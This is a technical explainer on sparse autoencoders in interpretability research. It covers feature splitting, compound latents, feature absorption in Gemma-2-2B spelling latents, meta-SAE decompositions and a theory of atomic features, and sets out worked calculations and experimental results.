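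| | Six component latents | Nine compound latents |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | one colour or one shape | (colour + shape) / √2 |
| Active latents per input (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Their values | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of values (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Loss with λ = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Compound latents reduce the L1 penalty more as the number of properties grows. If each input has m properties, the L1 is m with component latents and √m with compound latents. With four properties, compound latents halve the penalty from 4 to 2. However, the number of compound latents needed grows much faster. With three values per property, four properties need 12 component latents or 81 compound ones.

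Here too, the network has no dedicated feature for any combination, but someone who looked only at the compound latents' top-activating examples would find nine clean, interpretable concepts.

### Latents to spare

This argument assumes that the SAE has enough latents. If it has too few, a latent for "blue square" takes the place of a latent for something else. Suppose the network also represents "wooden" along a direction orthogonal to those for blue and square, and the SAE has only three latents. Training could assign one each to blue, square and wooden, or it could assign them to "only blue", "only square" and "blue square" and leave out wooden.

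With λ = 0.1, the compound latent lowers the loss by about 0.056 on each blue square, but leaving out wooden raises it by about 0.90 on each wooden object. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss only if blue squares are more than about 16 times as common as wooden objects. With λ = 0.5, a ratio of about 2.4 is enough. A fourth latent would be enough to represent everything in this example, but a real model always has more combinations than the extra latents can represent.

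Concepts in text differ in frequency by far more than a factor of 16, so common combinations could easily displace rare features. Templeton and colleagues measured how a concept's frequency affects whether it gets its own latent, using 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/n, where n is the number of latents that ever fire. This suggests that a dictionary would need about a billion such latents to have an even chance of including one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

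We would expect this pattern if an SAE's chance of learning a latent for a concept depended mainly on how common the concept is, whether or not the network has a dedicated feature for it. But a network might also be more likely to develop dedicated features for common concepts. Templeton and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because they trained their SAEs on text very similar to the model's training text.

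The absence of a latent is also hard to interpret. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. The rest may have dedicated features that a larger SAE would find, or the model may represent them by combining more general features. Their example is New York City, which the features "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would identify together.

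### Colours and shapes on their own

The nine compound latents work perfectly only because every input has both a colour and a shape. They cannot exactly reconstruct blue on its own, as in a clear sky. The best approximation activates all three blue latents equally, which adds some of each shape and leaves a squared error of 0.25. An SAE would need 15 latents to handle every case with one active latent: nine for the combinations, three for colours alone and three for shapes alone.

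Component latents are therefore more valuable when the components often appear on their own, and a small dictionary will probably keep them. The incentive to add compound latents remains, because once the six component latents are in place, each additional compound one lowers the penalty on one kind of coloured shape.

### Strengths that vary

The calculation also assumed that blue and square always have the same strength. Because a latent's decoder direction is fixed, the compound latent can only scale blue and square together. If a pale blue square has strengths of 0.5 for blue and 1 for square, the closest the compound latent can get is (0.75, 0.75). With λ = 0.1, this gives a loss of about 0.23, compared with 0.15 for the two component latents.

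The compound latent can still lower L1 if the "square" latent fires alongside it. The compound supplies (0.5, 0.5) with an activation of 0.71, and "square" supplies the remaining 0.5, so L1 is 1.21 instead of 1.5 with separate "blue" and "square" latents. L0 is 2 either way. Independent variation in the strengths of blue and square therefore weakens the incentive to learn the compound under an L1 penalty but doesn't remove it. On such an input, the compound has no advantage in a TopK SAE that allows two active latents.

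Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of the L1 result for a single feature that needs several dimensions, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in those dimensions. Even if an SAE already has enough latents to reconstruct every input, adding another direction lowers the loss when the L1 penalty is not too large. The proof assumes the best possible latent values for each input and does not cover TopK SAEs.

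Multi-dimensional features provide another explanation for splitting. In the language model Mistral-7B, for example, the representations of the months form a ring, and moving an activation around the ring changes which month the model predicts. If only one latent may fire at a time, an SAE needs many latents pointing in different directions to cover the ring. On a circle of radius 1, it takes 32 evenly spaced latents to keep the error below 0.1, and 315 to keep it below 0.01. If two latents may fire together, four are enough to reconstruct every point exactly.

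*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports this kind of tiling in SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents trained on a circle. The total loss fell only slightly as more latents divided up the circle. Tiling can be much more extensive in higher dimensions. In a synthetic test by Dalili and Mahdavi, halving L0 from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature from about 32 to about 647, while the number for a four-dimensional feature stayed at about eight.

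The resulting latents are slices of one feature, not compounds of simpler concepts or separate finer features. For example, a latent that fires on March and April may cover only one part of the ring of months.

### Toy experiments

*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* reports that sufficiently wide SAEs trained on toy models learn a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". The strength of such evidence depends heavily on the data. In one early experiment, researchers trained a network with two hidden dimensions on inputs that each had one of two colours and one of two shapes. The network represented the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of the other. The researchers then trained SAEs on the network's activations.

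In their initial dataset, the colour and shape of an input always had equal strength. As a reader pointed out, this put every activation on a diagonal, a direction that corresponds to a combination. The combinations were therefore the natural features of these activations, and the SAEs' training data contained no evidence of the original axes. The SAEs strongly preferred the diagonal directions, and only one of the five with the main settings found any component direction. The researchers agreed that the results on this dataset did not show SAEs learning compounds in place of the true features.

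They also tried strengths that varied independently between 0 and 1, so that the activations filled a square. To their surprise, the SAEs found the diagonals even more cleanly. The L1 penalty can explain this, because it slightly favours the diagonals on average. Both sets of directions can reconstruct every point exactly with four latents. For strengths a and b, the axis latents have an L1 of a + b, which averages 1. The diagonal latents have an L1 of √2 times the larger strength, which averages 0.94.

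When three quarters of the inputs had only a colour or only a shape, the SAEs found the component directions more often, but still not reliably. Changing the learning rate and λ did not fix this. Many of the SAEs also failed to reach the best solution for their training objective, so some of the results may reflect the difficulty of training in two dimensions. The experiments confirm that an SAE can learn compounds instead of their components even when strengths vary, but two dimensions and four features are too few to show how often this happens in language models.

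### Penalising similar directions

If splitting mostly comes from compounds, then latents such as "the in algebra" and "the in machine learning" have similar directions because both contain "the". One proposed remedy adds a penalty for similar decoder directions to the SAE's loss, which should push the SAE towards one latent for "the" and one for each topic. If the reconstruction hardly gets worse, the argument goes, the similar directions were probably artefacts.

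In a quick trial on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, the penalty lowered a reconstruction score from 0.846 to 0.828, while L0 rose from about 17 to 18. These changes are small, but they don't show that the penalty is harmless. The penalty is based on the assumption that the network's own features are nearly at right angles, whereas Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the network packs related features closely together. If they are right, the penalty would suppress real features, and the only sign might be a small loss of accuracy. In the toy experiments, two versions of the penalty failed to produce component latents.

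Another response is to tolerate the extra latents, since too much splitting may do less harm than too little. Researchers can group the pieces of a feature afterwards, while a latent that mixes unrelated features is harder to take apart. This approach is reasonable for tracing how a model produces an output, but it does not help determine whether "blue square" has a dedicated feature, because that question is about the number of pieces.

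### Which latents can coexist

The cost argument compares two complete dictionaries. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, instead asks which latents can appear together in a dictionary that no small change would improve. Under an L1 penalty, Dorrell derives a condition that every such dictionary must satisfy. For two latents it can be written as:

min r₂(x) ≤ −cos θ ≤ max r₂(x), over all inputs x with c₁(x) = 0

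where r₂(x) = (c₂(x) − m₂) / m₂

Here c₁(x) and c₂(x) are the latents' values, m₂ is the average of c₂ over all inputs, and θ is the angle between the two decoder directions. The quantity r₂ is −1 when latent 2 is off and positive when its value is above average. The condition therefore concerns the range of values latent 2 takes while latent 1 is off. It must also hold with the latents swapped.

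Suppose blue and square are each present on one input in ten, independently and with strength 1. When the blue latent is off, the square latent can be off (r₂ = −1) or on (r₂ = 9). The two directions are at right angles, so cos θ is 0, which lies between these values of r₂. The same holds with blue and square swapped, so the two latents can coexist.

A parent latent and its child cannot meet the condition unless they point in exactly the same direction. In Dorrell's example of "dog" and "labrador", the labrador latent is off whenever the dog latent is off, so r₂ is always −1 and the condition requires cos θ = 1. An optimal dictionary can avoid this by having a separate latent for each breed and none for dogs in general, which is feature splitting. It can also keep a general dog latent that does not activate on labradors, which is the feature absorption described in *A is for Absorption* (2024).

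An optimal dictionary will not have a general base64 latent that fires together with a latent for base64 digits, even if the network represents both. The absence of such a pair in the base64 example is therefore not evidence that the network lacks a hierarchy and represents only base64 letters, digits and encoded text.

The condition allows the latents for blue and square to remain, but it only concerns latents already in the dictionary, so it doesn't contradict the cost argument. Dorrell has a separate test for whether an additional latent could lower the loss. With the loss function used here, it could if the error on some input is longer than λ/2. With λ = 0.1, the two component latents reconstruct a blue square as (0.95, 0.95), because the penalty pulls each value down slightly. The error is (0.05, 0.05), and its length of 0.07 is above the threshold of 0.05. A dictionary with exactly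 two latents can therefore settle on blue and square, but a spare third latent lowers the loss by representing the blue squares instead.

Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, or about 14 million pairs, on the kind of text used to train the SAE. Violations appeared when Dorrell applied the same SAE to French and German Wikipedia, to code, or to other layers of the model. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words fired every time a latent for words like "as" did, so the two became parent and child. Whether two latents look like separate concepts or like a hierarchy depends partly on the text.

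The theory's condition is necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell tested it only on pairs and on sets of up to 100 latents. The theory also describes the best possible latent values for each input, which an SAE's simple encoder may not reach.

### What an unlimited dictionary would contain

Dorrell shows that an unlimited dictionary trained with an L1 penalty can end up with one latent per data point. Bricken and colleagues had expected it to recover the network's true features. Extra latents lower the penalty for the same reason as with the blue square. When two latents with different directions are active on an input, the length of their combined contribution is less than the sum of their values, because two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. A single new latent in the direction of that contribution gives the same reconstruction with a lower L1 penalty. If the number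 of latents is unlimited, training can repeat this for every input.

The number of latents can be smaller in practice. Inputs on the same ray from the decoder's constant vector can share a latent, and inputs very close to that vector need none. Large and small versions of the same activation therefore don't need separate latents, but activations with different proportions of blue and square do. With three colours, three shapes and fixed strengths, the process stops at nine latents. If the strengths vary continuously, there is one ray for each distinct proportion in the data.

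Real SAEs are far from this limit, and their encoders make it harder to reach because a weighted sum with a threshold cannot single out a point surrounded by others. But the limit undermines the idea that larger dictionaries must converge on the network's features. Even if the network has only a few features, an SAE can keep splitting them because they keep appearing in new combinations in the text.

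### Comparing a finer latent with its parts

Splitting shows that the model's activations differ between the cases that the new latents separate. If a model produced the same activations for letters and digits in base64, no SAE could separate them. But additive composition of color and shape features also gives blue squares different activations from blue circles, so a new latent for blue squares is only weak evidence that the model has a dedicated feature for them.

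The new latent's direction is more informative than its existence. In an additive network with a third, unused axis, a "blue square" latent points along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which lies entirely in the plane of the blue and square directions. In the mixed format, where blue squares produce (1, 1, 1), the latent points along (0.58, 0.58, 0.58), and a third of its squared length lies outside that plane.

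Bart and colleagues tried to break latents down into simpler components by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of other SAEs. In a dictionary of 24,576 latents for GPT-2 Small, one latent fired on the word "talk". In a dictionary twice the size, that latent split into seven, most of which contained the original talking component plus something else. The latent for "talk" as a noun also included a component for verbs used as nouns, and the latent for "talk" at the start of a sentence added one for imperatives.

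This looks like composition, but Bart and colleagues suspect that the broad "talk" latent had a component of its own largely because of the second SAE's training data. That data came from dictionaries of several sizes, so directions from the smaller ones appeared more often. Bart and colleagues also do not claim to have found atomic features, meaning features that cannot be broken down further.

A latent can also contain simpler directions even if the network has a dedicated feature for the concept. Bart and colleagues found components for science, famous people and Germany in a latent for Albert Einstein. They point out that these associations always accompany Einstein, so the sparsest solution is a single latent that adds them all. If GPT-2 also has a dedicated direction for Einstein, the same latent would include it. Their method leaves part of each latent unexplained, and that part could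 contain a dedicated direction.

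## Feature absorption: when a general latent fails to fire

If a latent for Albert Einstein already contains a direction for Germany, a separate Germany latent that fired on Einstein would add that direction a second time. An SAE can avoid this by keeping the Germany latent off whenever the Einstein latent fires. Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. A general latent fails to fire in some of the cases it seems to cover, and in those cases a more specific latent supplies the general direction along with its own.

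### Clean splits and arbitrary holes

Chanin and colleagues treat absorption as a harmful form of feature splitting. They work mostly with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it. In one of these SAEs, the concept "starts with L" has two latents, one for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and one for those that begin with a capital. In this ordinary split, the two latents together cover most of the concept, and the boundary between them is easy to describe.

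Under absorption, a general latent remains but fails to fire on some tokens that fit its apparent meaning. A "starts with S" latent may fire on most words that begin with S but not on "short". Neither the latent's apparent meaning nor its top-activating examples reveal this exception, since the examples only include tokens on which it fires.

To detect ordinary splits, the team trained linear probes on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found) and is 1 for a perfect classifier. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and each further latent by less than 0.01. For "N", no additional latent changed F1 by as much as 0.01. F1 rises noticeably when an added latent covers half of a concept, but hardly changes when it covers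 a single word.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for a different effect, in which apples, bananas and pears collapse into a shared "fruit" direction. The general direction survives and the specific ones disappear, so the paper's formula for when this happens doesn't predict when a general latent such as "starts with S" will fail to fire.

### A toy model with one parent and one child

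Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four features. They gave each feature a direction of length 1 in a 50-dimensional space, with all four directions at right angles to each other. Each input was the sum of the directions of the features present. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million such inputs, using an L1 penalty.

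When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly, with one latent for each. The team then made feature 1 a child of feature 0, so that it occurred only when feature 0 did. They kept its overall frequency at 5%. Features 2 and 3 still had clean latents of their own, but the other two latents changed:

| Latent | Fires when | Direction it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | feature 0 |
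| 1 | feature 1 is present | feature 0 + feature 1 |

Latent 0 still has exactly the right decoder direction, but its encoder has changed. The encoder now has a positive weight on feature 0 and an equal negative weight on feature 1, so their contributions cancel when both features are present.

The earlier two-dimensional example required an extra latent for "blue square", because blue and square each also occur alone. A child feature never occurs without its parent, so the child's latent can represent the sum of parent and child instead of the child alone. Absorption can therefore appear even when a dictionary has exactly as many latents as the network has features. It also doesn't depend on superposition, as Shi and colleagues point out, since the directions in this example do not overlap.

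### The saving in cost

The proof that absorption pays follows an SAE as it moves gradually from the intended solution to the absorbing one. Let v_P be the parent's direction and v_C the child's, and let δ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The two latents have these weights:

- The parent latent reads v_P − δv_C and adds v_P.
- The child latent reads v_C and adds v_C + δv_P.

When only the parent is present, the parent latent has value 1, the child latent has value 0, and the reconstruction is v_P. When both are present, the parent latent has value 1 − δ and the child latent has value 1. Their contributions sum to

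(1 − δ)v_P + (v_C + δv_P) = v_P + v_C

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, and only the sparsity penalty changes. If both features are present with probability p₁₁ and the parent alone with probability p₁₀, the average L1 from these two latents is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

In the toy model, p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, so the average falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Every small increase in δ lowers the average, so gradient descent can move toward full absorption.

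This version lets the child latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1, which most SAEs don't allow. With the length fixed at 1, the two values on a joint input add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This sum still falls at every step, from 2 to 1.41, so the incentive remains, but it is weaker because the average L1 ends at about 0.27 instead of 0.25.

### What the proof leaves open

Shi and colleagues stress that the argument covers a single family of solutions, indexed by δ. It shows that full absorption beats every other member of that family, but it does not rule out a better SAE outside it. It also assumes directions at right angles, features of constant strength and an encoder without biases.

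Other results partly fill this gap. As the case of dogs and labradors showed, Dorrell's condition allows absorption in an optimal dictionary but doesn't require it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) describes a proof for a single parent and child, from a 2026 research agenda by Lionel Levine. The proof shows that if the latent values are the best possible ones for each input, the globally optimal dictionary has one latent for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child, which is full absorption.

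Training does not necessarily reach this optimum. Plascencia ran an experiment proposed in the agenda, with 256 features in 64 dimensions and up to 128 parent-child pairs. None of 200 SAEs learned a latent that met a strict criterion for merging two features, even when every feature belonged to a pair. Nor did any of another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common optimisation method.

However, these SAEs also failed to recover the features. Inputs contained between four and eight features on average, but in the main experiment the SAEs with at least 256 latents used roughly 75 to 125 latents to reconstruct each input. A code is barely sparse when it has more active latents than the space has dimensions, so the result is weak evidence about the much sparser dictionaries used on language models. It is still a good reason not to assume that a proof about the optimum describes a trained SAE.

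### Partial absorption

Features in real networks probably don't have constant strengths, so Chanin and colleagues also let the parent's strength vary. The absorbing latent has a fixed direction, so it cannot adjust the parent's share separately from the child's, and the parent latent made up the difference. The parent latent's value was 1.00 when the parent occurred alone at full strength, but only 0.22 when the child was also present. With the child still present, the value fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and the latent did not fire when it was 0.75.

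Absorption can occur even when the child doesn't always imply the parent. In another run, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone the other 5%. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00. Many ordinary associations are about this reliable, so absorption may also affect pairs of features that aren't hierarchical.

Clear absorption also appeared when the team replaced the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. They trained a BatchTopK SAE, a TopK variant that limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, on 12 features including one parent-child pair. Using one latent for both parent and child leaves room within the limit for another feature, which improves the reconstruction.

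### The word "short"

Spelling is a convenient test in a real model because the right answer is known for every token and the hierarchy is strict (every occurrence of "short" starts with S). Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to give. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, then compared each probe with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to it. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs had latents that matched the probes' performance.

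One of these SAEs reads layer 3 and has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its best latent for "starts with S", number 6510, reaches an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of the S words the team checked but not on "short", although the probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires on "short" instead. Its top-activating examples are all variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so a researcher would naturally label it "short" without investigating further.

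The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But on the word "short", latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other S words, so it adds about the same amount of the S direction.

To test whether the model uses this small component, Shi and colleagues measured the correct letter's score (logit) minus the average score of the other 25 letters. They set one latent at a time to zero at the word "short" and recorded how far this margin fell. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back to the activations so that the SAE's inaccuracies would not affect the result. They report that zeroing latent 1085 lowered the margin by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5.

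This alone doesn't show which part of latent 1085 matters. Perhaps the model recognises the whole word and recalls its spelling from that. The team therefore repeated the ablation after projecting the probe direction out of the latent. If d is the latent's decoder direction and s is the probe direction, both of length 1, the remaining part is

d′ = d − (d · s)s

Removing only this remainder left the S component in the activation, and the model's answer hardly changed. The cosine similarity is 0.12, so the S component makes up 0.12², or about 1.4%, of the direction's squared length, yet it produced nearly all of the latent's effect on the first letter.

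### How often latents absorb

The "short" case concerns one latent in one dictionary. To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter, adding another as long as it raises a probe's F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splits, such as "l" and "L", from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens that the full linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
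3. Estimate how much each latent contributes to the model's answer on those tokens, with a fast approximation to ablation.
4. Count a case of absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the full probe correctly identifies as starting with the letter. It was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones. The highest mean rates Shi and colleagues reported in these sweeps were about 0.35. The rate showed no clear pattern by layer and varied widely between letters. Absorption also occurred in SAEs that the team trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, including TopK SAEs.

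The effect of width makes sense if absorption depends on specific latents being available. A small dictionary may have no latent for "short", in which case no word-level latent can replace "starts with S" on that word. A larger dictionary has more word-level latents, each of which can add another word on which the general latent fails to fire.

The exact rates are less certain than the trend. The team chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they say a range of values would work about as well. Shi and colleagues note that there is no estimate of how often the procedure wrongly counts a case as absorption. It also misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent still fires weakly, so the true rate could well be higher. The procedure stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because attention has by then copied the first letter to the position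 where the model gives its answer, so changing the activation at the original word has little effect.

All these measurements are about first letters. Spelling is unusual because one parent feature has thousands of children, most of them single tokens that have a good chance of getting their own latent. Absorption rates may be quite different for concepts like "animal" or "legal text".

### A latent that looks whole

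For "short", the dictionary shows one active latent with a clear label, and the "starts with S" latent is inactive. Ablations show that the activation still contains the same S direction that the probe finds in other words, and that the model uses it to answer. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the active latents alone that the model represents the word as a unit and doesn't represent its first letter separately.

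A latent that looks like a dedicated feature can therefore be a composition. Absorption also weakens the common inference that a general concept is absent when its latent does not fire. If a latent for deception did not fire on one kind of lie, the network might still represent that lie as deceptive, with a more specific latent supplying the deception direction.

The model may still have a direction for "short" alone. About 98.6% of the squared length of latent 1085's direction lies outside the S direction. That part may include a direction specific to this word, or it may consist of other shared directions, such as ones for adjectives or size. The experiment separated one known parent from the latent and did not decompose the rest.

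Absorption may also explain some failed interventions. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name a wrong first letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and setting the latent for another letter to its usual value. In the best SAEs this often worked, but the effect varied widely between words, with some changing completely and others not at all. If a word-level latent had absorbed the true letter, switching off the letter's main latent would do nothing. The team did not check how many of the failures had this cause.

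### Perhaps the model merged them

Absorption counts as an error only if the network has separate features for the parent and the child. Shi and colleagues point out that networks can merge correlated features too. A dictionary that copies the merged direction would then describe the network correctly, even if it didn't match the researcher's list of concepts. On this reading, latent 1085 represents a single direction that Gemma-2-2B uses for "short", which includes some of the S direction.

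The overlap of 0.12 is far more than chance would produce, since two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. But training would give a merged direction the same overlap, because spelling the word requires it. The ablations also can't show whether the model added S separately or as part of one fixed vector, because a later layer that reads the S direction gets the same signal in both cases.

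Better evidence would come from contexts where the two parts change independently. Suppose the S component of "short" became stronger in a spelling exercise than in a novel, while the rest of its representation stayed the same. Two separate features could produce this difference, but one fixed direction could not. In an SAE, the "starts with S" latent might fire weakly alongside the "short" latent, as the parent latent did in the toy model when its strength varied. Researchers could also trace which weights produce the S component. A mechanism that adds it to many S words, including "short", would suggest a shared feature.

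If the proportions never changed, we could not tell from the activations which reading is correct, which is the residuum problem again. The composed reading would still be simpler, because one S direction accounts for many words. That makes it the more natural account for first letters, but the argument is weaker for a parent with only two or three children.

### Hard and soft absorption in vision models

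Parent-child pairs are also common in images, where a tennis racket usually implies tennis. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of SAE, each with about 6,100 latents, on image representations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. For most types, they linked a general latent to a more specific one if the general latent was active in about 90% of the cases where the specific one was, giving more weight to cases where the specific latent fired strongly.

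Absorption can be hard or soft. In hard absorption, the parent latent doesn't fire when the child latent does, as with "short". In soft absorption, both fire, but stronger child activations suppress the parent. The toy model's partial absorption, with the parent latent at 0.22 instead of 1.00, is a similar effect.

To detect soft absorption, the team measured how often the parent latent fired at least as strongly as the child, and how well their activations correlated. Ordinary TopK SAEs did poorly on both measures, even though about a third of their latents for CLIP fitted into a sensible-looking hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs, which must reconstruct the input at several dictionary sizes or sparsity levels at once, reduced hard absorption but remained prone to soft absorption. An SAE with a built-in hierarchy made parents and children fire together more consistently, but their activation strengths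 were still poorly correlated. Most of its child latents were also no more specific than their parents.

The method cannot show how common hard absorption is. If a child latent had completely absorbed its parent, the two would never fire together, so the 90% rule would exclude the pair from the hierarchy before any measurement. The measures of soft absorption can also sometimes reflect reasonable differences in a model's confidence. In an example from Grandien and colleagues, a model may reasonably have higher confidence that a picture shows an egg than that it has to do with chickens.

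Without labelled parent directions like the spelling probes, it is hard to tell whether a weak parent latent is due to the SAE or the network. Broad trends were similar across all three models, which Grandien and colleagues take as a sign that the difficulty comes mainly from how SAEs are trained. They suggest that a less sparse dictionary whose parent and child latents fire consistently could be more useful than a sparser one without meaningful structure.

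## How dictionary size and sparsity change the answer

Even if less sparse dictionaries describe hierarchies better, whether a researcher finds a dedicated "blue square" feature still depends on the L0 and dictionary size they choose. Leask and colleagues argue that no dictionary size is the right one, because small dictionaries miss information and large ones contain compounds of simpler features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) argues that dictionaries do recover the network's own features as they grow, as long as enough latents can fire on each input.

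The dispute is about whether SAEs find what Leask and colleagues call canonical units. A canonical set of units is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its members do not break down further). If SAEs found such a set, a researcher could check whether it includes "blue square".

### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues used a method they call stitching to compare their eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries. They copy a latent from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measure the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had that information and now adds it twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

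For example, a dictionary with latents for blue and square reconstructs a blue square as (1, 1). Copying in a "blue square" latent changes the reconstruction to (2, 2) and raises the squared error from 0 to 2. The new latent only helps if it replaces the ones it overlaps with. The team therefore linked latents from the two dictionaries whenever their directions were similar enough, and swapped each linked group as a whole.

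Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so the team sorted the larger dictionary's latents by cosine similarity to the closest latent in the smaller one. They counted latents above 0.7 as reconstruction latents and those below as novel. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary were novel compared with the smallest. Adding all 657 to the smallest dictionary cut its error by almost 10%, closing roughly half the gap in error between the two. Adding novel latents raises L0, while swapping groups usually lowers it. The team alternated the two steps to move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288.

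One of the novel latents fires on "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. An equal sum of n orthogonal directions has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with each of them, so it would take about eleven orthogonal directions to build this latent. The "make sure" latent is therefore not a compound of two or three latents from the smaller dictionary, although it could be a compound of directions that the smaller dictionary also lacks.

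The cutoff can count a compound as novel even if the smaller dictionary contains all its parts. By the same formula, a compound of two equal parts has a similarity of 0.71 with each and only just counts as a reconstruction latent, but a compound of three equal parts has a similarity of 0.58 with each and counts as novel. Some of the 657 may be compounds of this kind, but the fall in error shows that many add information. The smaller dictionary is incomplete, so the absence of a latent from it means little.

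### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a meta-SAE, the kind of second SAE that split the "talk" latents into parts, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, with about four active for each direction. It explained 55% of the variance.

The Einstein latent broke down into science, famous people and Germany, as well as space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, words that start with R, and actions. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

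The team tested these decompositions by giving the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the active meta-latents and asking which of five SAE latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% by chance, so the meta-latents clearly carry information about the latent they make up. But the four wrong options were random latents, so knowing the rough topic would often be enough. For example, the meta-latents for rugby fit rounders about as well, since it is also a sport that starts with R and has players in Ireland.

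The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from an ordinary dictionary and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. This is good evidence that latents in a large dictionary contain sums of directions that a small dictionary represents separately.

The other 45% of the variance is easily large enough to include dedicated features. If a latent's direction is the sum of four shared components and one dedicated direction, all equally strong and at right angles, the dedicated direction accounts for only 20% of the squared length.

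A meta-SAE would also tend to miss such a direction. Each meta-latent helps to rebuild about 85 decoder directions on average (49,152 × 4 / 2,304). A direction that only the Einstein latent contains would help to rebuild just one, so using a meta-latent for it would usually reduce the total reconstruction error less than using one for a shared direction. The unexplained part could also consist of rarer shared components, or of noise from training the original dictionary. The experiment therefore shows that the Einstein latent contains simpler directions, but it provides very little evidence about whether GPT-2 also has a dedicated one.

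Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. When they used single latents to predict labels such as the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the best size depended on the dataset. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues assume that canonical units do exist and ask what SAEs should then find. They postulate that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, so every activation f(x) equals the sum of zᵢ(x) aᵢ over all features. There are M features, and at most K are active on any input. The strengths zᵢ(x) are never negative. The directions aᵢ have length 1 and are different enough that no two combinations of up to K features produce the same activation.

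They prove that this description is unique in a strong sense if every set of K features occurs together somewhere, with strengths that vary freely. No other dictionary can reproduce every activation exactly with fewer active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total can do so only by activating at least twice as many on some inputs. They therefore call the features atomic.

The coloured-shapes example does not meet the theorem's conditions, because blue never occurs with red and every strength is 1. It is therefore not a counterexample, even though the nine compound latents use one active latent where the six component latents use two. Once the strengths vary independently, as with the pale blue square, a single compound latent no longer gives an exact reconstruction. How well the theorem applies to a real network depends on how freely its features combine.

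Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M, so a second result, the recovery principle, describes what an undersized dictionary finds. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let p₍ⱼ₎ be the same share for the j-th most common feature. A dictionary with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m), where T(m) = Σⱼ p₍ⱼ₎ for j from m + 1 to M

T(m) is the total frequency of all features beyond the m most common. The constant C does not depend on m or M. A dictionary recovers the features that are common compared with the combined frequency of those it has no room for. As it grows, it recovers more features, starting with the most common.

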